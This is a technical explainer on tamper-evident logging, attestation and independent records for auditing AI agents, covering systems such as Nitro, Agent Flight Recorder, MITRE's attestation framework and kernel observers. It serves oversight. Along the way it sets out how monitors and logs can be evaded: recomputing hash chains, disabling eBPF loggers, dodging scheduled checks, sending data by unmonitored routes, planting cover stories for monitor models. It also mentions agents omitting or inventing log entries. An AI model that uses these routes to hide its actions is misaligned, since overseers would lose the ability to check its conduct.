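The logging machine then erases k(i). An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds k(1,001) and can compute every later key from it, but no earlier one. They can therefore forge new entries but can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 500. The auditor kept k(1) on another machine and can recompute every key.

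A logging system has to tag each entry immediately, because the entries that record a break-in are the ones the intruder most wants to change. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that an intruder who gains control quickly enough can edit entries still waiting in the queue.

Erasing keys also doesn't prevent truncation, in which the intruder deletes everything after entry 900, for example, and claims that nothing happened afterwards. If the system stores a readable tag for each point in the log, the first 900 entries still match their tag. Zhao and colleagues show that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, has this weakness.

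Their own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag for the whole log:

T(i) = T(i − 1) ⊕ G(k(i), entry i)

Here G is a MAC and ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two strings of bits. The memory contains only the latest tag. To cut the log back to entry 900, the intruder would need T(900). Computing it from T(1,000) would require the keys for the last hundred entries, which no longer exist. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being correct.

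A running tag shows that somebody changed the log but not where. Nitro therefore saves an encrypted copy of the tag from time to time. The auditor recomputes the tags from the beginning, and the original entries are intact at least up to the last saved copy that matches. An intruder can't decrypt an old copy, because Nitro erases the secret that encrypted it.

### The cost of tagging every entry

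Nitro records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting a process. It could therefore record what an agent's scripts do outside the harness's wrappers. It runs in the Linux kernel using eBPF, a feature that lets administrators add small programs to the kernel without rebuilding it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the extra processor time logging took on a 36-core virtual machine, repeating each experiment 30 times. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better under extreme load and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary software such as a web browser. QuickLog2 added 16% to 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored.

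They also measured the share of log data each system lost under extreme load. The table shows three of their seven tests. eAudit is a fast logger without cryptographic protection, and the second row shows the results after they added Nitro's tagging method to it.

| System | Mail server | Repeated reads and writes | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
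| eAudit with tagging | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |

In the mail server test, the log that QuickLog2 protected was missing 94% of its data. Nitro avoids most of this loss by giving each processor core its own key and tag, so that the cores don't wait for one another, and by controlling when it moves entries out of memory. It can leave entries in memory for longer because an intruder can't alter a tagged entry undetected, even there.

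Even a 2% loss could cause trouble in an audit. If an overload destroys an entry after Nitro has tagged it, the final tag won't match the remaining entries, and the auditor will see the same failure as after a deletion.

Another version, Nitro-R, saves space by dropping repeated events before tagging them. In the tests, it treated identical calls by the same process within one second as repeats. This is sensible for a program that reads the same file repeatedly, but the log won't show how many times an agent tried a forbidden action. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems and other uses where integrity matters more than storage.

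In tests based on two published attacks, Nitro detected the altered log every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. It saved an encrypted tag after every entry in these tests, but its normal design saves them less often and would locate a change less precisely. Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and an outsider can't check its tags without the secret that the auditor holds.

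### Merkle trees

A customer who disputes one refund shouldn't have to download the shop's entire log. Checking an early entry against the end of a hash chain requires hashing every entry in between. A check with a Merkle tree takes far fewer hashes, and Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to use one for tamper-evident logs.

To build a tree, the logging system hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Suppose four entries have the hashes a, b, c and d. The root is

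H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To check the third entry, the customer computes c from it and asks the shop for two other values, d and H(a, b). With these, the customer can compute H(c, d) and then the root. If the result matches a root that the customer already trusts, the entry was in the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For 2^20 entries, a little over a million, the customer needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 million. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

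If the customer gets the root from the shop at the time of the dispute, the shop can build a new tree without the disputed refund and supply that tree's root instead of the original.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

The shop can prevent this suspicion by giving a checkpoint to another party before any dispute arises. A checkpoint is a short summary of the log at one moment, such as the Merkle root and the number of entries. If an auditor stores one every hour, rewriting the entries it covers will make the log inconsistent with the stored copy. Whoever controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint, which may cover up to an hour.

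A dishonest shop could also keep two logs from the start, showing the customer one with the £400 refund and the auditor one without it. Both logs have valid signatures and correct Merkle trees, and each party's checkpoints match the log they saw. This is called a split view. The customer and the auditor can detect it by comparing checkpoints, because two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the signer kept two versions.

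Customers and auditors rarely talk to each other, so a third party called a witness can make the comparison for them. The witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new checkpoint only if the new log extends the old one. Customers and auditors reject any checkpoint without the witness's signature.

Using several witnesses reduces the need to trust any one of them. Suppose there are five witnesses and every checkpoint needs four signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

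### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in a prototype for AI agents. It intercepts each tool call and creates a record with eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the system checked, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- the result
- the documents and tool outputs that the agent used
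- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that delegated the task

Recording the proposal, the command and the result separately should help an investigator. If the model proposed a £40 refund and the harness sent a command for £400, the investigator could see where the number changed. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it may be confidential and model providers may forbid customers to log it. This omission can hinder an investigation, since the METR and Redwood investigators relied on written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

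The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every batch, typically of 100 events. It then combines each tree's root M(t) with the previous batch's result:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

The scheme publishes only R(t) and a link to the previous value on a blockchain. The blockchain then serves as a public store of checkpoints, and removing a whole batch breaks the link to the next one. Each event's content can stay encrypted elsewhere under its own key, so a company can show an auditor three of 1,000 events without revealing the rest.

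To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

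There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the final event, because no later event contained its hash.

The first three rows are weak evidence of how the software would perform against a capable attacker. Judging by the pattern of results, the simulated attacker apparently edited events without changing the later hashes. A real intruder could recompute the rest of the chain, as in the three-entry example, along with any Merkle trees stored on the same machine. Only a checkpoint stored elsewhere would then expose the change. The tests are better read as confirmation that the software performs its checks correctly.

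The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to finish a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. At those rates, recording 10,000 events would take about three and a half seconds, excluding the time to send the transactions. This would hardly affect an agent that waits a second or more for each tool call.

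The recorder also made logs easier to search. In one test, a text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only that one. The improvement came from giving each kind of information its own field and didn't depend on the cryptography.

### A blockchain or an ordinary witness

In principle, a witness that had signed the original checkpoint could also have exposed the second version of the log, but Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test one. They argue that the blockchain's main advantage is that the parties don't have to agree on a witness in advance.

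Suppose the shop's agent hires a translation agent from a company it has never dealt with, and the companies later disagree about who authorised an email. If they had no common witness at the time, they can't appoint one afterwards to vouch for the original logs. Both could have published checkpoints to a public blockchain from the beginning without consulting each other. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log (a public append-only log run by a chosen operator) may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one beforehand.

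The cost depends on how often the recorder publishes. At one event per second, publishing every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed to rewriting. The researchers estimate that covering 100,000 events this way, a little over a day's worth, would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing every ten events would cut the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, so actual costs will vary.

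Under this design, anyone checking a log also has to trust the shop to identify its own blockchain account. A dishonest shop could give the translator one account and the auditor another, then publish a different history through each. To prevent this, the parties would need to agree in advance on a directory of accounts that they all trust.

The blockchain doesn't store the events, so if the shop loses or withholds them, the published value proves that the shop committed to something, but nobody can recover the events from it. The shop could also delay publishing while it rewrites recent entries, so somebody has to watch for late checkpoints. For a shop that mainly has to satisfy its own auditor, regular checkpoints sent to an ordinary witness seem the better choice.

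### What software holds the key

A signature identifies a key but doesn't show what software used it. A shop could replace the recorder with a program that omits large refunds and sign the resulting log with the same key. Remote attestation addresses this by using a computer's hardware to sign a record of the software the computer is running.

It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system can't read or alter. The check works as follows:

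1. The recorder starts in the protected area and creates its signing key there.
2. The auditor sends a random number.
3. The processor produces a report containing the random number, a hash of the loaded software and a hash of the recorder's public key. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The auditor checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the software's hash with that of an approved version, and confirms that the random number is correct.

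The random number prevents the shop from reusing an old report. If everything matches, the auditor knows that the approved recorder holds the signing key. As long as the protected area keeps the key secret, the shop can't use a different program to sign a false log with it.

Attestation doesn't establish that the recorder received true information. If a compromised refund tool reports a false amount, an attested recorder will log and sign it. Identity documents issued to running programs have a similar limit. They authenticate "the container and not the content", according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

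### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

Many systems perform attestation only at startup, but an attacker can alter a program later. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to repeat the checks while the system runs, every 60 seconds by default. MITRE developed the framework with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary.

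The framework divides the evidence into three layers. The first covers the hardware and its built-in software, the second the programs loaded onto it, and the third the system's behavior as it runs. For AI systems, the second layer can include the model's weights, its safety settings and a list of approved data sources. An operator could therefore detect a swapped model or an edited system prompt.

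A component called the appraiser compares the evidence with approved values and returns a verdict of pass, alert or fail. Another component, the publisher, sends the verdict to the organisation that relies on the machine. The framework recommends giving the machine its decryption keys only while it passes, so that a failure quickly makes the machine useless to an attacker.

Spina and colleagues also consider a publisher that lies. Each message has a signature and a rising number, so the publisher can't replay an old passing result. If messages stop arriving, the organisation treats the machine as untrusted. The framework also puts the appraiser's results in a public append-only log, where anyone can compare them with the publisher's messages. This check works only if the results reach the log by a route that the publisher doesn't control, and Spina and colleagues don't specify the route in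 their discussion of lying publishers.

Checking once a minute can miss brief changes. If an intruder alters a part of the kernel that the system inspects only at these checks, then restores it 20 seconds later, the check has a one in three chance of catching a change made at a random time. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the check completely. The framework also supports checks on demand, which an organisation could make at unpredictable times.

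A more serious problem is that many AI agents run in Python. Spina and colleagues warn that their measurements work best on compiled programs and files that don't change, and may miss code that a program loads or generates while running. If an intruder replaced a harness's logging method in memory after startup, the program's files could still match the approved version. Monitoring the program's behaviour might not help, because writing a false log entry looks much like writing a true one.

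The framework also excludes attacks that change only data or exploit a program's logic, and it places prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. An agent can follow a planted instruction using approved software and connections, and still pass every check.

The programs that collect logs may need monitoring too. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, writes that an attacker with administrator access can alter an eBPF program after the kernel's one-time safety check. His company, Invary, sells protection against this. He says Invary has tested systems that missed hostile activity because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls. Nitro is also an eBPF program, so an intruder could presumably disable it too. That would be consistent with Nitro's security claim, which covers only entries from before the intruder took control.

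An auditor also has to decide whose verification to accept. Some attestation reports depend only on the chip maker's certificates. For others, a cloud provider checks the hardware's report and issues a signed statement. If that provider also operates the agent, it is helping to certify its own system.

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is still a draft specification and includes no detection rates. The comment period listed on its page ran until 31 August 2026.

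### Two IETF drafts

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, in April 2026. At that time, it was an individual submission to the IETF group that works on identities for running software. It mainly combined existing standards, and its security sections were still marked "TODO".

The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, which could mean anything from a hash chain on the harness's own disk to a log whose checkpoints go to several witnesses. The local chain alone might satisfy a lenient reading of the draft, but an intruder who controlled the harness could recompute it. An operator who wants protection from that intruder should also erase old keys and send checkpoints to another party.

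A separate IETF draft defines a format for agents' audit records. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it requires a SHA-256 hash chain but makes signatures optional, and it has no Merkle trees or published checkpoints. Without signatures, anyone who can write to the file can alter the log and recompute the hashes, as the intruder did in the three-entry example, and the change will go undetected unless somebody else has kept the original final hash.

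## Independent records and the test of completeness

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed the refund agent's entries since the harness wrote them. To find out whether the harness recorded every refund, the shop needs to compare the log with another record, such as the payment service's own list of payments.

Accounting standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). Accountants test completeness by starting from an outside source and looking for each item in the books. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao adapts this method to agents and proves, within a simple model, that no audit can support certain claims without a record that somebody else wrote.

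### Two histories, one log

A claim such as "our agent is safe" is too vague to check. Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the necessary records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The model has two kinds of record writer. The audited party, meaning the agent together with its operators, keeps its own log and can sign the entries. This party can leave actions out, but it never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change or forge their records.

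Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent in March. In one case, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In another, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if C exists and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable".

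By Zhao's lemma, if two histories leave the same records and a claim is true in only one of them, a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable" for both.

The first corollary is that an auditor who relies on the independent records can never find the claim supported if a violation could be added to any history without changing those records. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the harness signs only the entries it wrote, and those are the same with or without email C. A checkpoint held by another party would also match either way. The same applies to approvals. If only the agent records them, a month in which nobody approved an email could leave the same records as a month in which someone did.

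The model also explains why Zhao's audit rules require less evidence to reject a claim than to support it. If one email is proven to be unapproved, the claim that every email was approved is false in every history that fits the records. Records of a thousand approved emails can't prove the claim, because an unapproved email may have gone unrecorded.

An approval missing from the records counts as a violation only if those records are complete. A rule against emailing journalists would be easier to test, because a single email delivered to a journalist would break it.

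The proofs follow almost directly from the model, and they concern certainty. A sample can still give useful evidence. If an auditor picks 30 emails at random from the gateway's list and finds all of them in the agent's log, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the log omits fewer than 10% of the emails on that list. But the auditor needs the gateway's list to draw the sample.

### The fourth email

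In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent logged three emails when the mail gateway had delivered four. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to a claim that the auditor can check: whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a person had already approved the recipient and the attachment.

Three systems keep records. The agent writes a signed, hash-chained log. The mail gateway logs each delivery and computes a hash of the attachment. An authorisation server, which issues the agent's permissions, logs the approvals.

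| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery | Met the policy |
| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server has no approval | Violated the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's records for that hour | Undecidable |
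| Fourth | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no approval | Undecidable |

The second email contradicts the claim if the server's approval records are complete. The confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own software wrote it and the policy requires approval from the server. Reporting a violation for the third email would be a mistake, because its approval may have been in the lost records.

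To reconcile the logs, the auditor compares them in both directions. The auditor checks each delivery on the gateway's list against the agent's log and finds that the fourth is missing from the log. If the agent sent that email, it broke the policy. If a person sent it from the same account, the claim doesn't cover it, and the agent's log may be complete. A gateway record of which program submitted each email would have settled the question.

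The auditor checks each entry in the agent's log against the gateway's list and finds all three there. An entry with no matching delivery could mean that the delivery failed, the email took another route, the gateway lost its record, or the agent invented the email.

The auditor has to match individual emails by identifier, recipient and content, because an omitted email and an invented one would cancel out in a comparison of totals. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give an example from a service that monitors web pages. Of 298 pages whose content changed between visits, 294 had the same length as before, so a check on length alone would have missed almost every change.

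Even perfect records would not show whether the person who approved an email understood what they were approving. Zhao also made up the records in this case and hasn't tested how often auditors who use the method reach the right verdict.

### When the assumptions fail

Real agents and gateways can break the model's rules. Relaxing those rules adds possible histories without removing the two that leave identical logs, so a self-written log still can't support the claim. The finding against the second email is more likely to fail when the rules are relaxed.

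The model assumes that the audited party never invents an action, but a harness can invent one. Dai and colleagues showed this by making a harness add false text to its log. Suppose a person sent the second email from the shared account, and an intruder then added an entry to the agent's log to blame the agent. The gateway would confirm the delivery, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had broken the policy.

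The model also assumes an honest second writer, and whether a writer is independent depends on who is being audited. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. That may be good enough for a manager checking the agent's team. But the firm controls all three logs, so if a client accuses it of leaking a document, the recipient's mail server would provide better evidence.

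Lastly, a gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent can use a web browser, it could send the document from a webmail account, and the firm's gateway would have no record of it. The agent could also upload the document to a file-sharing site. An upload isn't an email, so the claim could be true even though the document had leaked.

Operators therefore need to block other routes and specify what each record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out. The web monitoring service had to exclude 82 of its 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the download had stopped at exactly the size limit. A hash of a truncated page is valid, but it is evidence only about the part that arrived.

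### Possible second writers

Several kinds of system can keep a second record of what an agent does, and each has different blind spots.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The calls that pass through it, with their arguments and replies | Calls by other routes, and whether a tool's reply is true |
| Authorisation server | The permissions it issues and who approved them | Whether the agent used them |
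| Receiving service | The requests it receives and what it did in response | The agent's dealings with anyone else |
| Kernel-level observer | Processes and files on one machine | The purpose of an action and its effects on other machines |

A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools, forwards each call and writes its own record. In the *Mandato* (2026) design, the real tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't bypass it. This protects only the servers the operator configured this way. *HANSARD* (2026) also numbers each channel's records to reveal gaps, but this doesn't cover channels without an observer.

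The gateway should run as a separate process, so that compromised agent software can't replace it as easily as it could replace AgentTrace's wrappers. The gateway in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also removes the signing keys from the settings it passes to tool servers, so a compromised server can't use them to forge records. This gateway distinguishes four outcomes of a call: the call succeeded, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed during the call. If the refund tool crashes in the middle of a call, the shop knows to check with the payment service whether the money moved.

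A gateway can prevent some omissions by writing the log entry before allowing the action. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls a log complete "by construction" when no action can take effect before its entry is saved. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this standard, since a bug could skip the entry while the action still takes effect.

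The delay is small. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that also checks calls against security rules, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, an error that a gateway that only kept records would not make.

An authorisation server's records can show that a manager approved a £400 refund but not that the agent paid it, so they are most useful alongside a record of payments. If the server loses the record of an approval, the operator may still be able to produce the signed permission that the agent received.

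The service that receives a request can also sign a record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. The agent's access token contains the agent owner's public encryption key, and the issuer signs the token so that nobody can substitute another key. When the agent calls a service, the service writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and reply. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then find and decrypt the receipts without relying on the company that operates the agent.

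Sello's main weakness is that it depends on services taking part, and Figuera concedes they currently have no reason to. A service that doesn't take part leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service could collude with the operator. The owner can verify each receipt but can't be sure of having them all. For payments, an ordinary bank statement already serves much of this purpose.

### Agent-Warden and the view from the kernel

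A tool gateway, like a logging wrapper, may record only that a script started. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles the script's later requests to start programs or open files, so a monitor there can record those requests too.

Such an observer can use eBPF, as the logging system Nitro does, to attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. The program then runs whenever the relevant event occurs, such as a process starting. It can store data between events and send it to an ordinary program for analysis.

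*Agent-Warden* uses eBPF to track what an agent has influenced. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process marks any file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it is linked to its final state.

The researchers tested this with an agent that started a script. The script wrote a file and had another program rename it, and an unrelated monitoring script later started a program that read it. Langfuse, which traces events inside an application, did not connect the later read to the agent. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines.

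Those 120 runs all repeated one prepared sequence, so they show that the rules work reliably on that sequence, but not how many connections the tool would miss or wrongly add during an agent's ordinary work.

To measure the overhead, the researchers ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. On a 16-core AMD machine, this took 0.2% longer with one version of the tool and 1.1% longer with the other. On a smaller ARM machine, it took 3.5% longer with either version.

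Agent-Warden's records, like other operating-system records, don't show the purpose of an action. The tool doesn't track network connections, so it can't show where an agent sent data. It also misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, which an attacker could use to avoid being recorded. It records only successful file operations, so an agent's failed attempts to read a forbidden file would not appear. It keeps its marks on files in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts.

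Other observers try to infer the purpose of an agent's actions from its conversation with its model. *AgentSight* copies outgoing messages before the agent's software encrypts them, and replies after the software decrypts them. It then links each reply to the actions that follow, partly by looking for actions within half a second. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

*AgentLoupe* attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes the label on through files. In one test, it traced the cron attack described earlier to the conversation in which the agent installed the job. *AgentLoupe* slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8%, and its developers haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. Both tools ask a second language model to interpret the events. That model reads text an attacker may have written, so a planted cover story could mislead it, just as such stories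 mislead AI security analysts.

Outside observation has gaps in ordinary software too. In *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, Krasnovsky (2026) tried it on three applications with their own tracing switched off. One eBPF tool gathered enough evidence to model all seven operations tested in two of the applications, but the results depended on which communication protocols the tool supported.

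### When both records fail together

Suppose an attacker hides a harmful action from the agent's log with probability 60% and from the gateway's record with probability 10%. If the two failures are independent, both records omit the action in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of cases. If the failures share a cause, both records can omit it in up to 10% of cases, because the gateway's record omits it in only 10% of cases overall.

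| Which records contain the harmful action | Independent failures | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 40% |
| Only the gateway's | 54% | 50% |
| Only the agent's | 4% | 0% |
| Neither | 6% | 10% |

Either way, the records differ on at least half of the harmful actions, and every difference gives an auditor a reason to investigate. But when the overlap is greatest, the agent's log adds no coverage because it contains no harmful action that the gateway missed.

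In the earlier refund agent example, a clean result left a 0.62% chance of misconduct when 60% of misconduct went unrecorded. When the monitor reads both records, the chance falls to 0.11% if the records fail independently and 0.15% if their failures overlap as much as possible.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the cases in between. They apply it to auditors who miss the same faults, but it works equally well for records. If the records miss an action with probabilities a and b, and the correlation between the failures is r, the probability that both miss it is

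ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here that is 6% plus 14.7% times r. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 7.5%, and one of 0.27 brings it to the 10% limit.

Adding more records of the same kind may not help much. Suppose a shared failure disables every recorder in 5% of cases, and otherwise each recorder independently misses 10% of actions. Two recorders would both miss an action in 5.95% of cases, and three would all miss it in about 5.1%, but adding more could never bring the figure below 5%. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor.

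Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Theorists later explained that this happens because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

Records can also fail together for more obvious reasons. One administrator's password may open both stores, or one flood of traffic may overload both systems. If the harness and the gateway send their records to the same collector, an intruder there can drop both copies. An attacker who knows what each record covers can also choose an action that neither would contain, such as an upload through an unmonitored website. Both records are then certain to miss that action, however rarely they miss actions on average.

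### Cost, privacy and a compromised second writer

Most of the effort of adding a second record usually goes into connecting it to the first. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers agents in financial services, reports that developers had built tools without case or session identifiers, so the team had to change every tool's interface to trace actions across systems. A second record also needs storage. In Dai and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, the outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version.

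Staff also have to investigate the mismatches. If the shop's agent pays 10,000 refunds a month and 0.5% of the entries fail to match for harmless reasons, staff have 50 to look into, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. To reduce this work, the shop might reconcile every large refund and only a random sample of the small ones.

Personal data can also leak from a second record. Tools that read an agent's decrypted conversations may collect customers' complaints, passwords and medical details. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed for the audit and limiting access and retention. In the email case, the gateway's log can contain a hash of the attachment instead of the document. This works less well for short values, since anyone could hash every refund amount up to £1,000 and see which one matches.

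A Sello receipt has an encrypted body, but its readable header identifies the service's key and contains a hash of the agent's access token. Anyone who reads the public log could therefore count how often the holder of a particular token used each service.

The system that writes the second log may itself be compromised. An intruder who controls only the gateway can delete its record of an email, but the agent's log will still list that email, so an auditor who compares the two logs will find the difference. The auditor will then need a third source, such as the recipient, to determine which log is false. If the intruder controls both the gateway and the harness that writes the agent's log, they can put the same false account in both logs.

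A gateway is also an attractive target, since it may hold the credentials for every tool and could change both a call and its record. Kernel observers can be compromised too. Agent-Warden depends on a trustworthy kernel that the agent can't control, so it's a poor safeguard for an agent with administrator rights. Operators should give the second record different administrators and credentials from the first, and treat any unexplained gap in it as an alarm.

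For the refund agent, the payment service's statement is probably the best place to start. The shop already receives it, and neither the agent nor the shop's staff can edit the service's copy. The statement lists every refund from the shop's account at that service, whichever program requested it. It can't show whether a manager approved a refund, so the shop would also need approval records that the agent can't write.
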